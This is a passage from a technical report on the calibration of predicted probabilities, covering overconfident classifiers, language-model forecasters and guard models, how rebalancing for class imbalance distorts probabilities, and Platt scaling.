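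Textbook theory misses the effect because it holds the number of parameters fixed while the number of cases grows. Under that assumption, the error at a given prediction is about equally likely to be positive or negative. Bai and colleagues found a consistent bias, including in simulations of realistic size. With 100 parameters and 10,000, 2,000, 1,000 or 400 cases, logistic regression was overconfident at every size, and more so with fewer cases. Their formulas imply that a prediction of 90% means a true frequency of about 89% with 100 cases per parameter, and about 84% with 20. Half the cases in these simulations are positive, so 20 cases per parameter means ten events per parameter.

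The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, but Bai and colleagues also found the pattern in photographs. They fitted a logistic regression to 25,000 images from five categories, with 3,072 numbers describing each image, and it was overconfident on new images. The overconfidence got worse when they replaced the real labels with labels drawn at random from the fitted model's own probabilities, which guaranteed that the logistic form was correct.

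A penalty on large weights generally reduces calibration error, although the penalty that gives the best accuracy may not give the best calibration. Overconfidence is also not inevitable, since Bai and colleagues constructed an artificial alternative to the logistic curve that led to underconfidence, but only for predictions between 50% and 51%.

### Naive Bayes and repeated evidence

The naive Bayes classifier starts from the odds implied by the base rate and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence in a positive case divided by its probability in a negative one. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent within each class.

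Suppose a disease has a base rate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and a blood test is abnormal in six out of seven patients with the disease and one out of seven without it. An abnormal result has a likelihood ratio of 6, so it raises the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. A normal result has a ratio of 1/6 and lowers the probability to 1.8%. Now suppose the hospital's records list the same result twice under different names. Naive Bayes multiplies by the ratio twice and predicts 80% after an abnormal result and 0.3% after a normal one, although the true risks are still 40% and 1.8%.

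The calibration slope is 0.5, as it is for Model 3, because the gap in log-odds between the two kinds of patient has doubled. But this model also overestimates risk, with an average prediction of 17% against a base rate of 10%, whereas Model 3 underestimates it. Few datasets contain exact copies of a measurement, but many contain measurements that largely repeat one another, such as weight and waist size. The more of these a naive Bayes model uses, the further its predictions move towards 0 and 1.

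### Learners that push inward or outward

*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared the distortions that different learning methods produce. Naive Bayes pushed probabilities towards 0 and 1, as the example suggests. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each added to improve on those before it, gave probabilities that were too far from 0 and 1. On a reliability diagram, they produce the S-shaped curve typical of an underconfident model. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana attributed this distortion to maximum-margin methods in general, which try to keep training cases well away from the decision boundary. Neither bias appeared in neural networks or in bagged trees, which average trees trained on random resamples of the data.

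The finding on boosted trees is a poor guide to current software, because popular libraries such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost normally minimise log loss for two-class problems and so fit probabilities directly. Their predictions start from a constant, and each new tree moves them further apart. Stopping after too few trees leaves predictions too close to the average, and adding too many overfits. The same library can therefore produce underconfident or overconfident predictions, depending on its settings and the data.

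Some recent measurements found gradient-boosted models close to calibrated. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports calibration slopes of 0.97 to 1.02 where the average predicted risk of default was about 9%, and 0.87 to 1.14 where it was about 50%, so the slopes fell on both sides of the ideal value of 1. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) found XGBoost already so well calibrated that recalibrating it could make it worse.

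*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) reports much less favourable results. Across 150 combinations of dataset and cross-validation fold, Spiegelhalter's test found significant miscalibration in 40% for CatBoost, 81% for LightGBM and 97% for XGBoost. A perfectly calibrated model would fail about 5% of the time. These figures use the absolute value of the test's Z statistic, so they do not show whether the predictions were too extreme. Z also grows with sample size, so a failure need not mean a large error. Still, the results show that a developer cannot assume a model is calibrated just because the library minimises log loss. The calibration slope on held-out cases would show both the direction and the size of the error.

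### Neural networks after 2017

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found neural networks well calibrated, but a decade later Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that newer networks were poorly calibrated. One image classifier they tested had an average confidence of 87% but an accuracy of 72%. They identified the depth and width of the network as important influences on calibration, along with two training techniques: weight decay, which penalises large weights, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers.

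Overconfidence is commonly explained by large networks memorising their training data and then raising their confidence to reduce the loss further, as happens on separable data. This cannot be the only cause, because Bai and colleagues showed that a small, correctly specified model is overconfident too.

Guo and colleagues also popularised a simple correction called temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds by one number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls predictions towards 50%, and a temperature of 2 would correct Model 3 exactly. It worked on most of their image and document datasets, and researchers now use the fitted temperature as a measure of overconfidence. The 2017 percentages describe older networks, and language models have to be measured separately.

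### Language models as forecasters

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked language models for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, such as a claim that a drug raises the activity of a gene. They gave the models up to 16 related experimental results, but not the one that settled the question. Half of the 6,000 test hypotheses were true, and always predicting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

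Four models without special training did worse than that: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (0.288), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (0.277), and the open model Qwen3 with and without written reasoning (0.297 and 0.334). Yet their AUROCs ran from 0.66 to 0.75, so they could tell more likely hypotheses from less likely ones. Igoe and colleagues then fitted Platt scaling on half of the cases in each field of biology and applied it to the other half. The Brier scores fell by between 0.077 and 0.102, to between 0.200 and 0.232, and the AUROCs barely changed.

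Most of the untrained models' deficit therefore came from how their probabilities were scaled. Claude Opus 5 trailed the best of the team's three task-trained versions of Qwen3 by 0.100 before rescaling and by 0.029 after both were rescaled. The three trained models gained at most 0.007 from rescaling because they were already close to calibrated. The remaining gap reflects knowledge that rescaling cannot supply. The test also suited rescaling, because the labels used for fitting came from the same field as the scored cases and had the same even mix of true and false hypotheses.

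Igoe and colleagues describe the untrained models as underconfident because their stated probabilities for hypotheses were too low on average, which this report calls underestimation. The same models were overconfident about each new result, changing their probabilities too much in response. The team compared each change in a model's log-odds with the change that the outcomes justified, which gives a kind of calibration slope for updates. The slope was 0.13 for Qwen3 without reasoning, so that model's updates were about eight times too large. All the other models also had slopes below 1, though for one, a trained version of Qwen3, the difference from 1 was not statistically significant.

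### Content-moderation classifiers

Many platforms now use language models to decide whether a message is harmful. The model outputs a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and developers compare the probabilities of those two words to get a risk score. Models trained specifically for this job are called guard models.

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. Several gave most of their answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. The lowest average ECE for any guard was still 0.144 on users' messages and 0.114 on AI replies. Calibration was worse on adversarial prompts designed to trick the AI. WildGuard still classified these prompts well, with an F1 score (which combines the share of harmful messages caught and the share of flags that were correct) of 92.8%, but its ECE was 0.349.

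Newer tests show that a model can be overconfident whether it overestimates or underestimates harm. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose open models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed only 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Llama greatly overestimated harm and OLMo underestimated it, yet both were overconfident in the strict sense, with fitted temperatures of 9.0 and 2.7 respectively. A temperature of 9 lowers a probability of 99.99% to 74%.

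Fitting one temperature per model cut the ECE on held-out items by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It could not change any verdict, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number never moves a prediction across 50%. After scaling, Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of harmless items, though with less confidence. Part of the bias came from the format of the question. When Hu replaced the letters with "flag" and "do not flag", the direction of the error reversed in four of 12 tests, all with the models OLMo or Gemma. A model's probability therefore depends on its prompt, so a correction fitted with one wording may not suit another.

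For all six models, asking for a confidence rating from 1 to 10 gave better calibration than using the word probabilities. Llama's ECE fell from 0.368 to 0.189 and OLMo's from 0.127 to 0.040. The guard models were also better calibrated on average than the general-purpose ones (0.13 against 0.205) on datasets with no known overlap with their training data. Hu used an equal mix of harmful and harmless items, but harmful messages are usually much rarer on a real platform, which changes the correct probabilities.

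*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 guard models on data that the paper's own model had not seen in training. The table shows five of them. The ranking measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks harmful items above harmless ones. The other columns are averages that include an extra dataset of harmless prompts.

| Guard model | Ranking (higher is better) | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
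|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.483 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.479 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.326 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.474 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.687 |

Qwen3Guard ranked best but was far from the best calibrated. Llama Guard 4's Brier score was about half that of a constant 50% prediction, but its log loss was more than twice the constant's 0.693. That combination is typical of a model that occasionally assigns almost no probability to the correct label.

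Lek and colleagues attribute overconfidence to the fact that most guards are trained to predict a single verdict word. Such a guard can give a near-certain verdict because of a phrase like "credit card details". Their LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how probable the message's text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, and compares the two. It had the best average on all three calibration measures. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, because the better calibration could come partly from the underlying model or the training data. When they ran the same model in the ordinary verdict-word way, they reported its ranking and F1 scores, which were lower, but not its calibration.

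Reasoning before the verdict can make a classifier's probabilities almost unusable. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared two guards for text and images, one that gives only a label and one that reasons first. The label-only guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.043, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.015. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. Temperature scaling cannot separate cases with identical scores, so a platform that wanted fewer false alarms had almost no room to raise the threshold. When limited to one false alarm per 100 harmless items, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones.

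Self-reported confidence has a similar weakness in some models. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) asked language models to classify hate speech and report their confidence. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well for GLM and DeepSeek, with AUROCs of 0.925 and 0.904, but less well for MiniMax, at 0.778. MiniMax reported confidence of at least 0.9 on 84% of its errors, so a platform that sent only decisions below 0.9 to human reviewers would catch just 16% of them.

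## How class imbalance changes predicted probabilities

Class imbalance, in which one class is much rarer than the other, does little harm to predicted probabilities by itself. The probabilities become much less accurate when developers rebalance the training data so that the model trains on equal numbers of positives and negatives, which makes it overestimate the probability of the rarer class. People often blame overconfidence on the imbalance, but in the projects behind this claim, developers have usually rebalanced the data too.

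### What a model learns from unaltered data

Logistic regression shows why rarity alone does not distort the average prediction. Developers usually fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed outcomes most probable. The model normally has an intercept, a constant that it adds to the log-odds of every case. As the intercept changes, the log-likelihood changes at the rate

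Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ),

the number of positives minus the sum of the predicted probabilities. At the best fit this rate is zero, so the two are equal. With 100 positives among 1,000 training cases the average prediction is exactly 10%, and with 10 positives it is exactly 1%. The usual penalties on large weights leave the intercept alone, so the result holds for penalised models too.

A model trained on unaltered data should give new cases from the same population an average predicted probability close to their event rate. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues checked this in simulations with event rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. The models they trained on unaltered data had median calibration intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03, where 0 is perfect.

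Much of the worry about imbalance comes from accuracy, the share of cases that a model labels correctly. When 1% of cases are positive, labelling every case negative is 99% accurate. At that base rate, the models trained on unaltered data labelled almost every case negative when the cut-off was 50%, and their median sensitivity was 0%. Their probabilities were still right on average. They missed the positive cases because the cut-off was too high for a simulated population in which hardly anyone had a true risk anywhere near 50%.

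King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, found that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events such as wars, even with thousands of cases. Part of the error comes from the fitted weights. In a model with only an intercept, the fitted log-odds are too low on average by roughly 1 / (2 × the number of positives). That is 0.05 with 10 positives and 0.005 with 100, so this bias depends far more on the number of positives than on their percentage.

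The other part comes from treating the fitted log-odds as exact. If a model estimates a risk of 1% and the log-odds have a standard error of 0.5, the true risk could be further above 1% than below it. Averaged over that uncertainty, the risk is about 1.1%. The average prediction on the training cases still equals the base rate, so overestimates for some cases offset underestimates for others.

King and Zeng give corrections for both parts. Paul Allison, in Statistical Horizons' *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, sees a case for always using penalised likelihood, which takes almost no extra computing time. The best-known version, by David Firth, also shifts the predicted probabilities. In a model with no inputs, it works like adding half a positive case and half a negative case to the data, so with 10 positives in 1,000 cases it predicts 1.05% instead of 1%. These errors are small compared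 with those that rebalancing causes.

### Why rebalancing multiplies the odds

Developers rebalance in several ways. Random undersampling removes negatives until the classes are the same size, and random oversampling copies positives. SMOTE, the most popular method in clinical prediction, creates synthetic positives. It picks a real positive and one of its nearest neighbours among the other positives (usually one of the closest five), then places a new case at a random point on the line between them. Class weights leave the data unchanged and make each error on a positive count for more in training.

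Bayes' rule gives the effect on the probabilities. Let π be the base rate, and let x stand for everything the model knows about a case. Then

P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = π / (1 − π) × P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0).

As in naive Bayes, the odds that a case is positive are the odds implied by the base rate multiplied by a likelihood ratio. Here a single ratio covers everything the model knows. Random undersampling or oversampling leaves the likelihood ratio alone, because it picks cases within each class without regard to x. It changes only the base-rate factor, which becomes 1 when the classes are equal. The odds that a model learns from balanced data are therefore the true odds multiplied by

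(1 − π) / π.

With a base rate of 10%, this is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, which turns Model 1 into Model 2. Counting cases gives the same answer. The table shows the running example after a developer keeps all 100 positives and a random 100 of the 900 negatives.

| Group | Positives | Negatives | Share positive | Negatives kept, on average | Share positive after undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 686 | 2% | 76.2 | 15.5% |
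| B | 26 | 174 | 13% | 19.3 | 57.4% |
| C | 60 | 40 | 60% | 4.4 | 93.1% |

The last column contains Model 2's predictions. The patients have not changed, and a model that fits the balanced data perfectly will still predict the wrong probabilities for the population the data came from.

Class weights have the same effect on a model that minimises log loss. If positives count w times as much as negatives, the expected loss for a case with true risk q and prediction p is −wq ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). This loss is lowest when the predicted odds are w times the true odds. A weight of 9 on the positives therefore also produces Model 2.

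Balancing adds ln((1 − π) / π) to the log-odds of every prediction, where π is the base rate. A case whose true risk equals the base rate therefore gets a predicted probability of 50%, whether the base rate is 30% or 1%. In theory, then, balancing causes overestimation but not overconfidence.

### Simulations and patient data

The formula predicts calibration intercepts of −4.60, −2.20 and −0.85 at base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested those base rates with 3 to 24 predictors and training sets of 2,500 or 5,000 cases. They ran each setting 2,000 times with both ordinary and ridge-penalised logistic regression, and tested the models on 100,000 new cases. With undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE, the median intercepts were −4.5 or lower at a 1% base rate, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −0.7 or lower at 30%.

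Their ovarian tumour data also fit the formula. In the training set, 19.2% of the tumours were malignant, for which the formula gives an intercept of −1.44. The six models trained on rebalanced data had intercepts between −1.32 and −1.50, while the two trained on unaltered data had intercepts of 0.05 and 0.06. An intercept of −1.44 means the predicted odds are about 4.2 times too high, so a woman with a true risk of 10% would get a prediction of about 32%.

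Rebalancing also caused errors that the formula does not account for. In the simulations, SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, oversampling pushed the median calibration slopes below 1, which is overconfidence in the strict sense. Undersampling was sometimes worse because it discards data. With 2,500 cases, a 1% base rate and 24 predictors, it left about 25 positives and 25 negatives. The models overfitted this small sample, and the ordinary regression often failed to converge to finite weights.

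Logistic regression is the simplest case, but developers now often use more flexible methods. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to support vector machines, random forests, XGBoost and two ensembles that undersample internally. The study simulated 18 settings, with base rates of 50%, 20% and 2%, and compared no correction with four kinds of resampling. In every setting, the uncorrected models were calibrated at least as well as the corrected ones. The corrected models overestimated risk.

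Carriero and colleagues also report that recalibration could not always correct the miscalibration. That finding is limited because they re-estimated only the intercept, which does not change a slope below 1.

*Tipping the Balance*, by Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), reports the largest test on real patients. They retrained clinical models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, first on the original data and then after undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. Discrimination barely changed, with typical AUROC changes of −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling (not statistically significant) and −0.01 for SMOTE. But the Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080, a large deterioration given that many of the uncorrected models scored below 0.1.

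Their results also show where the odds formula works and where it fails. The table compares the formula's predictions with the intercepts they observed for some of the models.

| Outcome and model | Base rate | Formula | No correction | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Raised ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.38 | −1.32 | −1.27 |
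| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

Undersampling shifted every model's predictions by about the expected amount. Oversampling and SMOTE did the same for logistic regression. But in the model of death within 48 hours, oversampling produced less than a third of the expected shift, and SMOTE about an eighth.

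A likely reason is that a flexible model can isolate the added cases. If a decision tree puts one patient who died in a branch of their own, ten copies of that patient fall into the same branch and change nothing elsewhere. Synthetic patients can be even easier to isolate. If a dataset records smoking as 0 or 1, SMOTE may create a patient with a value of 0.4, and a tree can learn that such values always mean a positive. Real patients never have these values, so this rule hardly affects their predictions. A model can't isolate the effect of undersampling in the same way, because undersampling removes negatives throughout the data.

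Two of the ten datasets gave odd results. The logistic regression for cardiovascular death was badly calibrated even on the original data, with an intercept of −3.30 and a Brier score of 0.201 for an outcome that affected about 3% of patients. Balancing would produce an intercept close to this, so the original pipeline may already have included class weights. In the weekly hypoglycaemia data, the stated base rate of 9.6% cannot be correct for the test cases. The uncorrected XGBoost model was well calibrated and had a Brier score of 0.138, but always predicting 9.6% would score 0.087 at that base rate, and a calibrated model cannot score worse than always predicting the base rate.

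### Moving the threshold instead

Developers usually rebalance training data so that the model catches more positives, and rebalancing does have that effect. On the ovarian tumour data, models trained without rebalancing had a sensitivity of about 30% and a specificity of 96% at a 50% cut-off. After rebalancing, sensitivity rose to 69–75% and specificity fell to 74–78%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues got results in the same range without rebalancing by lowering the cut-off to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data.

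Under the odds formula, balancing the classes moves a true risk equal to the base rate to 50%. A 50% cut-off on the rebalanced model therefore selects the same cases as a base-rate cut-off on a calibrated model. In the running example, Model 2 with a 50% cut-off and Model 1 with a 10% cut-off both select groups B and C, but only Model 1's probabilities are calibrated.

A cut-off at the base rate also weights errors in a way that few developers would defend. A miss counts as 99 times as bad as a false alarm when the base rate is 1%, but only about 2.3 times as bad when it is 30%.

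The standard metrics for imbalanced classifiers do not show whether predicted probabilities are correct. Many researchers use the G-mean, the square root of sensitivity times specificity, at a fixed cut-off of 50%. At that cut-off, Model 1 has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95.6%, for a G-mean of 0.76. Model 2 has a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 76.2%, for a G-mean of 0.81. Model 2 therefore appears better, although the two models rank the cases identically and only Model 1 gives correct probabilities.

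*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) compared SMOTE with no resampling in 636 combinations of dataset and learning method. SMOTE made the Brier score worse in 470 of them. It gave better results than no resampling in 83.5% of combinations on G-mean, 49.7% on AUROC and 34.3% on the area under the precision–recall curve. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the cut-off on the training data gave a higher G-mean than SMOTE did, by a median of about 0.04.

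The review also examined how 71 empirical studies had evaluated resampling methods. None reported a calibration measure. Of the 69 that proposed a new method, 68 concluded that their own was the best overall. Because studies like these did not measure calibration, researchers could recommend rebalancing for 25 years without noticing how it changed the predicted probabilities.

Resampling the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets is a common mistake that can hide the problem even from researchers who check for it. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications do this. The test set is then balanced too, and Model 2's predictions are exactly right on a balanced test set. A project that made this mistake could publish a perfect reliability diagram for a model that predicts a 57% risk when the true risk is 13%.

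### When the positive class is the common one

Rebalancing raises the predicted probability of the rarer class, which is not always the positive class. In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, Zeng, Yusufujiang and colleagues (2026) built models on 1,377 stroke patients at one hospital in Kashgar, China, and tested them on 1,015 patients at another. The positive class, arrival more than 4.5 hours after the first symptoms, made up 80.9% of patients at the first hospital and 83.2% at the second. SMOTE therefore created synthetic patients who had arrived within 4.5 hours.

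The logistic regression trained with SMOTE underestimated the risk of delay. Its calibration intercept was +1.10, compared with +0.28 without SMOTE. At +1.10 the predicted odds are a third of what they should be, so a prediction of 60% corresponds to a real risk of about 82%. The Brier score was 0.180 with SMOTE and 0.122 without. Predicting the second hospital's base rate for everyone would have scored 0.140, which is better than the model with SMOTE but worse than the model without it. The AUROC was also slightly better without SMOTE, at 0.774 against 0.756.

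The shift was smaller than the 1.44 that the formula gives for a base rate of 80.9%, and it did not appear in every version. When Zeng and colleagues used all 36 candidate features instead of a selected 19, the logistic model's Brier score was 0.125 with SMOTE and 0.130 without, and they do not explain the difference. Most of the other learning methods had better Brier scores without SMOTE, with either set of features.

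One of the datasets in *Tipping the Balance* shows the reversal more clearly. It covers patients with sepsis, 92.6% of whom survived, and survival is the positive class. The formula gives an intercept of +2.53, and the observed intercepts were +2.53 for oversampling and +2.54 for undersampling and SMOTE. The model used gradient boosting, like the one for death within 48 hours that showed little of the shift, but it had only three inputs: age, sex and the number of sepsis episodes. Thousands of patients share the same values, so the trees cannot isolate the copies.

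### Where rebalancing has helped

SMOTE can improve the ranking somewhat with little harm to the probabilities. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets of 768 to 8,000 cases, with between 1.9 and 70 negatives for every positive. The table gives averages over the datasets, both learning methods and ten repetitions.

| Training | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
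|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered data | 0.052 | 0.111 | 0.850 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.114 | 0.867 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.863 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.113 | 0.861 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.177 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.108 | 0.848 |

SMOTE added 0.009 to the ECE and 0.017 to the AUROC, and someone who needs only a ranking might accept the worse calibration. Both learners are flexible, which fits the explanation that such models can isolate synthetic cases. Platt scaling then corrected the probabilities, but the gain in AUROC disappeared. Platt scaling does not reorder cases, so the loss probably occurred because Liu set aside 30% of the training cases to fit it. Liu did not apply Platt scaling to a model trained on unaltered data, so the last row is not evidence that SMOTE followed by recalibration beats recalibration alone.

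Undersampling worsened calibration by far the most. On the dataset with 70 negatives per positive, it raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the fact that only about 50 training cases remained, because a random balanced sample of the same size gave an ECE of 0.397. But that sample was balanced too, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the small training set from the effect of changing the class odds. The change in odds could produce an error this large by itself. A model with no skill, trained on equal classes, predicts about 50% for every case, and since 1.4% of cases in this dataset are positive, its ECE would be almost 0.49.

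Oversampling helps weak learning methods more than strong ones. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark in which György Kovács tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets. SMOTE raised the average AUROC of support vector machines from 0.857 to 0.900 and of single decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. Later studies in the same review found no such gain for strong methods such as tuned random forests and gradient boosting, which most developers would now choose for tabular data.

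Andersen and colleagues found one clear gain in ranking, where undersampling raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 for a random forest that predicted low blood glucose in intensive care. The original forest was severely overconfident, and undersampling also raised its calibration slope from 0.11 to 0.56. However, the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. The dataset held about 3.7 million measurements, so undersampling left tens of thousands of positives and as many negatives, which few medical projects could match.

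Class weights have made software that scans computer logs for signs of failure less confident in its errors. Li, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Too Sure to Be Safe*, measured detectors' average confidence in their wrong predictions. For abnormal logs, which are rare, class weights cut it from 0.996 to 0.718, while resampling reduced it only slightly. The reduction matters in practice because operators have no reason to recheck a failing system that a detector is 99.6% sure is healthy.

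Lower confidence on errors does not show that the weighted detector's probabilities are right. In the running example, with a 50% cut-off, Model 1 makes 80 errors with an average confidence of 75%, although every probability it gives is correct. Model 2, whose probabilities are wrong, makes 228 errors with an average confidence of only 65%. Li and colleagues also report lower ECE and Brier scores with class weights, but only for the abnormal class, where overestimating risk lowers the error.

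Some evidence that seems to favour rebalancing results from the choice of test set. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, which makes predictions for a new table from labelled examples without further training. McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, gave it examples with different class mixes from 11 datasets. It was well calibrated when the examples were balanced, but its predictions shifted increasingly towards the majority class as positives became rarer.

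The test sets, however, were always half positive. If TabPFN correctly learns from its examples that 5% of cases are positive, its predicted odds will be 19 times too low on these test sets, and a case it puts at 5% would have a 50% chance of being positive. This shift would produce the reported bias even in a perfect model. On clinical data that kept their natural base rate of 21.6%, Andersen and colleagues found an uncorrected TabPFN well calibrated, with an intercept of 0.07 and a slope of 0.96.

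McDowell and colleagues got the best results by leaving the examples unchanged and setting the cut-off at the base rate. This raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 0.710 to 0.793. Undersampling reached 0.779 and needed less computing, because TabPFN's running time grows with the square of the number of examples. Oversampling lowered balanced accuracy to 0.621. TabPFN also ranked examples somewhat less accurately when positives were rare. On one dataset of 25 examples, the AUROC fell markedly when 10% were positive, which left two or three positives to learn from.

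### Undoing the shift with a formula

Collecting a balanced sample is sometimes sensible. King and Zeng assembled 303,814 records, one for every pair of countries in every year since the Second World War, of which 1,042 (0.34%) were of pairs at war. A record of a war provides far more information about the causes of war than a record of a peaceful pair, such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia. A researcher could use a case-control design, as epidemiologists call it, collecting every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs. This would save up to 99% of the cost of gathering data, with little loss of precision.

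The probabilities from such a sample need correcting, and Bayes' rule supplies the formula. Let π be the true base rate and π* the share of positives in the training data. Then

corrected odds = predicted odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π* / (1 − π*)].

King and Zeng call this prior correction. After 1:1 balancing, the last factor is 1, so the formula multiplies the odds by π / (1 − π). For Model 2, this divides the odds by 9 and restores Model 1's predictions. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni and colleagues, 2024) tests a correction of this kind with logistic regression and tree-based models, in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. Calibration was very poor without the correction, and the corrected models generally did better.

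Prior correction needs the true base rate but no new labelled cases, and it keeps the cases in the same order. It assumes random selection within each class. King and Zeng give the example of a researcher who compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The patients differ from the others in more than their cancer, since they all sought medical care and had the right tests. The sampling has therefore changed the likelihood ratio as well as the base rate, and adjusting for the base rate cannot correct the likelihood ratio.

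SMOTE also changes the likelihood ratio. Its synthetic positives lie between real ones, so they concentrate in the middle of the positive class and never extend its edges. Prior correction did not help when Liu applied it to gradient-boosting models trained on SMOTE data. The ECE went from 0.090 to 0.096, a change well within what chance could produce, and on a dataset of census records it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu concludes that no formula based on the base rate alone can correct a model trained on SMOTE data, and presents the changed likelihood ratio as a plausible explanation that still needs formal analysis.

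The intercepts that Andersen and colleagues report suggest a simpler reason, and also that Liu's conclusion is too broad. Prior correction subtracts the whole theoretical shift in log-odds, but a flexible model trained on SMOTE data may have picked up only a little of it. In the model of death within 48 hours, SMOTE shifted the log-odds by 0.36 and the formula would subtract 3.03, so odds that were 1.4 times too high would become about 14 times too low. In the logistic regression on coronary disease, SMOTE shifted the log-odds by 2.05 and the formula would subtract 2.08, so the correction would be almost exactly right.

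Developers cannot tell from the training procedure how far correcting for class imbalance has shifted a particular model's predicted probabilities. Measuring the shift requires labelled cases that were not used in training and still have their natural mix of positives and negatives. Developers can also use these cases to correct both the level and the spread of the log-odds, whereas prior correction and the intercept-only method of Carriero and colleagues correct only the level.

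## Platt scaling, step by step

Platt scaling corrects a model's log-odds with two numbers, one that shifts them and one that rescales them. John Platt devised it in 1999 for support vector machines, which do not produce probabilities.

### What support vector machines lacked

A support vector machine gives each case a score f, its signed distance from the boundary between the classes. Training sets the unit of distance by penalising positives that score below 1 and negatives that score above −1.

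Platt (1999) wanted probabilities so that users could weigh the consequences of errors and combine one classifier's output with others, as a speech-recognition program does when it combines guesses about single sounds into a word. *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods* reviews several earlier approaches. Training the classifier on log loss from the start produces probabilities but gives up sparseness, the property that a support vector machine's predictions depend on only some of the training cases. Vladimir Vapnik's method required solving a system of equations for every new case. Other researchers fitted a bell curve to the scores of each class and applied Bayes' rule.

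Platt left the machine's training alone and added a curve afterwards:

P(Y = 1 | f) = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B)).

The log-odds of this probability are −Af − B. Setting a = −A and b = −B gives the form used here:

log-odds = a × score + b.

A is normally negative, so a is positive. Each extra unit of score adds a to the log-odds, and b is the log-odds of a case exactly on the boundary. If a = 2 and b = −1, a score of 1.7 gives log-odds of 2.4, or a probability of 92%, and a score of 0.4 gives log-odds of −0.2, or a probability of 45%. The 50% point falls at a score of 0.5 rather than at the classifier's own boundary of 0, so the curve can also move the cut-off.

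Silva Filho and colleagues explain that the method is called "scaling" because the scores are distances rather than probabilities, so strictly speaking there is nothing to recalibrate. In Platt's tests on three datasets, the support vector machine with the added curve gave probabilities about as good as those of a classifier trained on likelihood, and it stayed sparse.

### The objective and the softened targets

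To fit a and b, an analyst minimises the log loss on the calibration set,

F = −Σ [tᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)],

where pᵢ is the probability that the curve gives case i and tᵢ is a target. If the targets are the outcomes themselves, 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, this is a logistic regression with the score as its only input, and any statistics package can fit it. When the scores are a model's log-odds, it is also the regression that gives the calibration slope, with the letters swapped: Platt's a is the slope.

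Platt used slightly softer targets. With N₊ positives and N₋ negatives in the calibration set,

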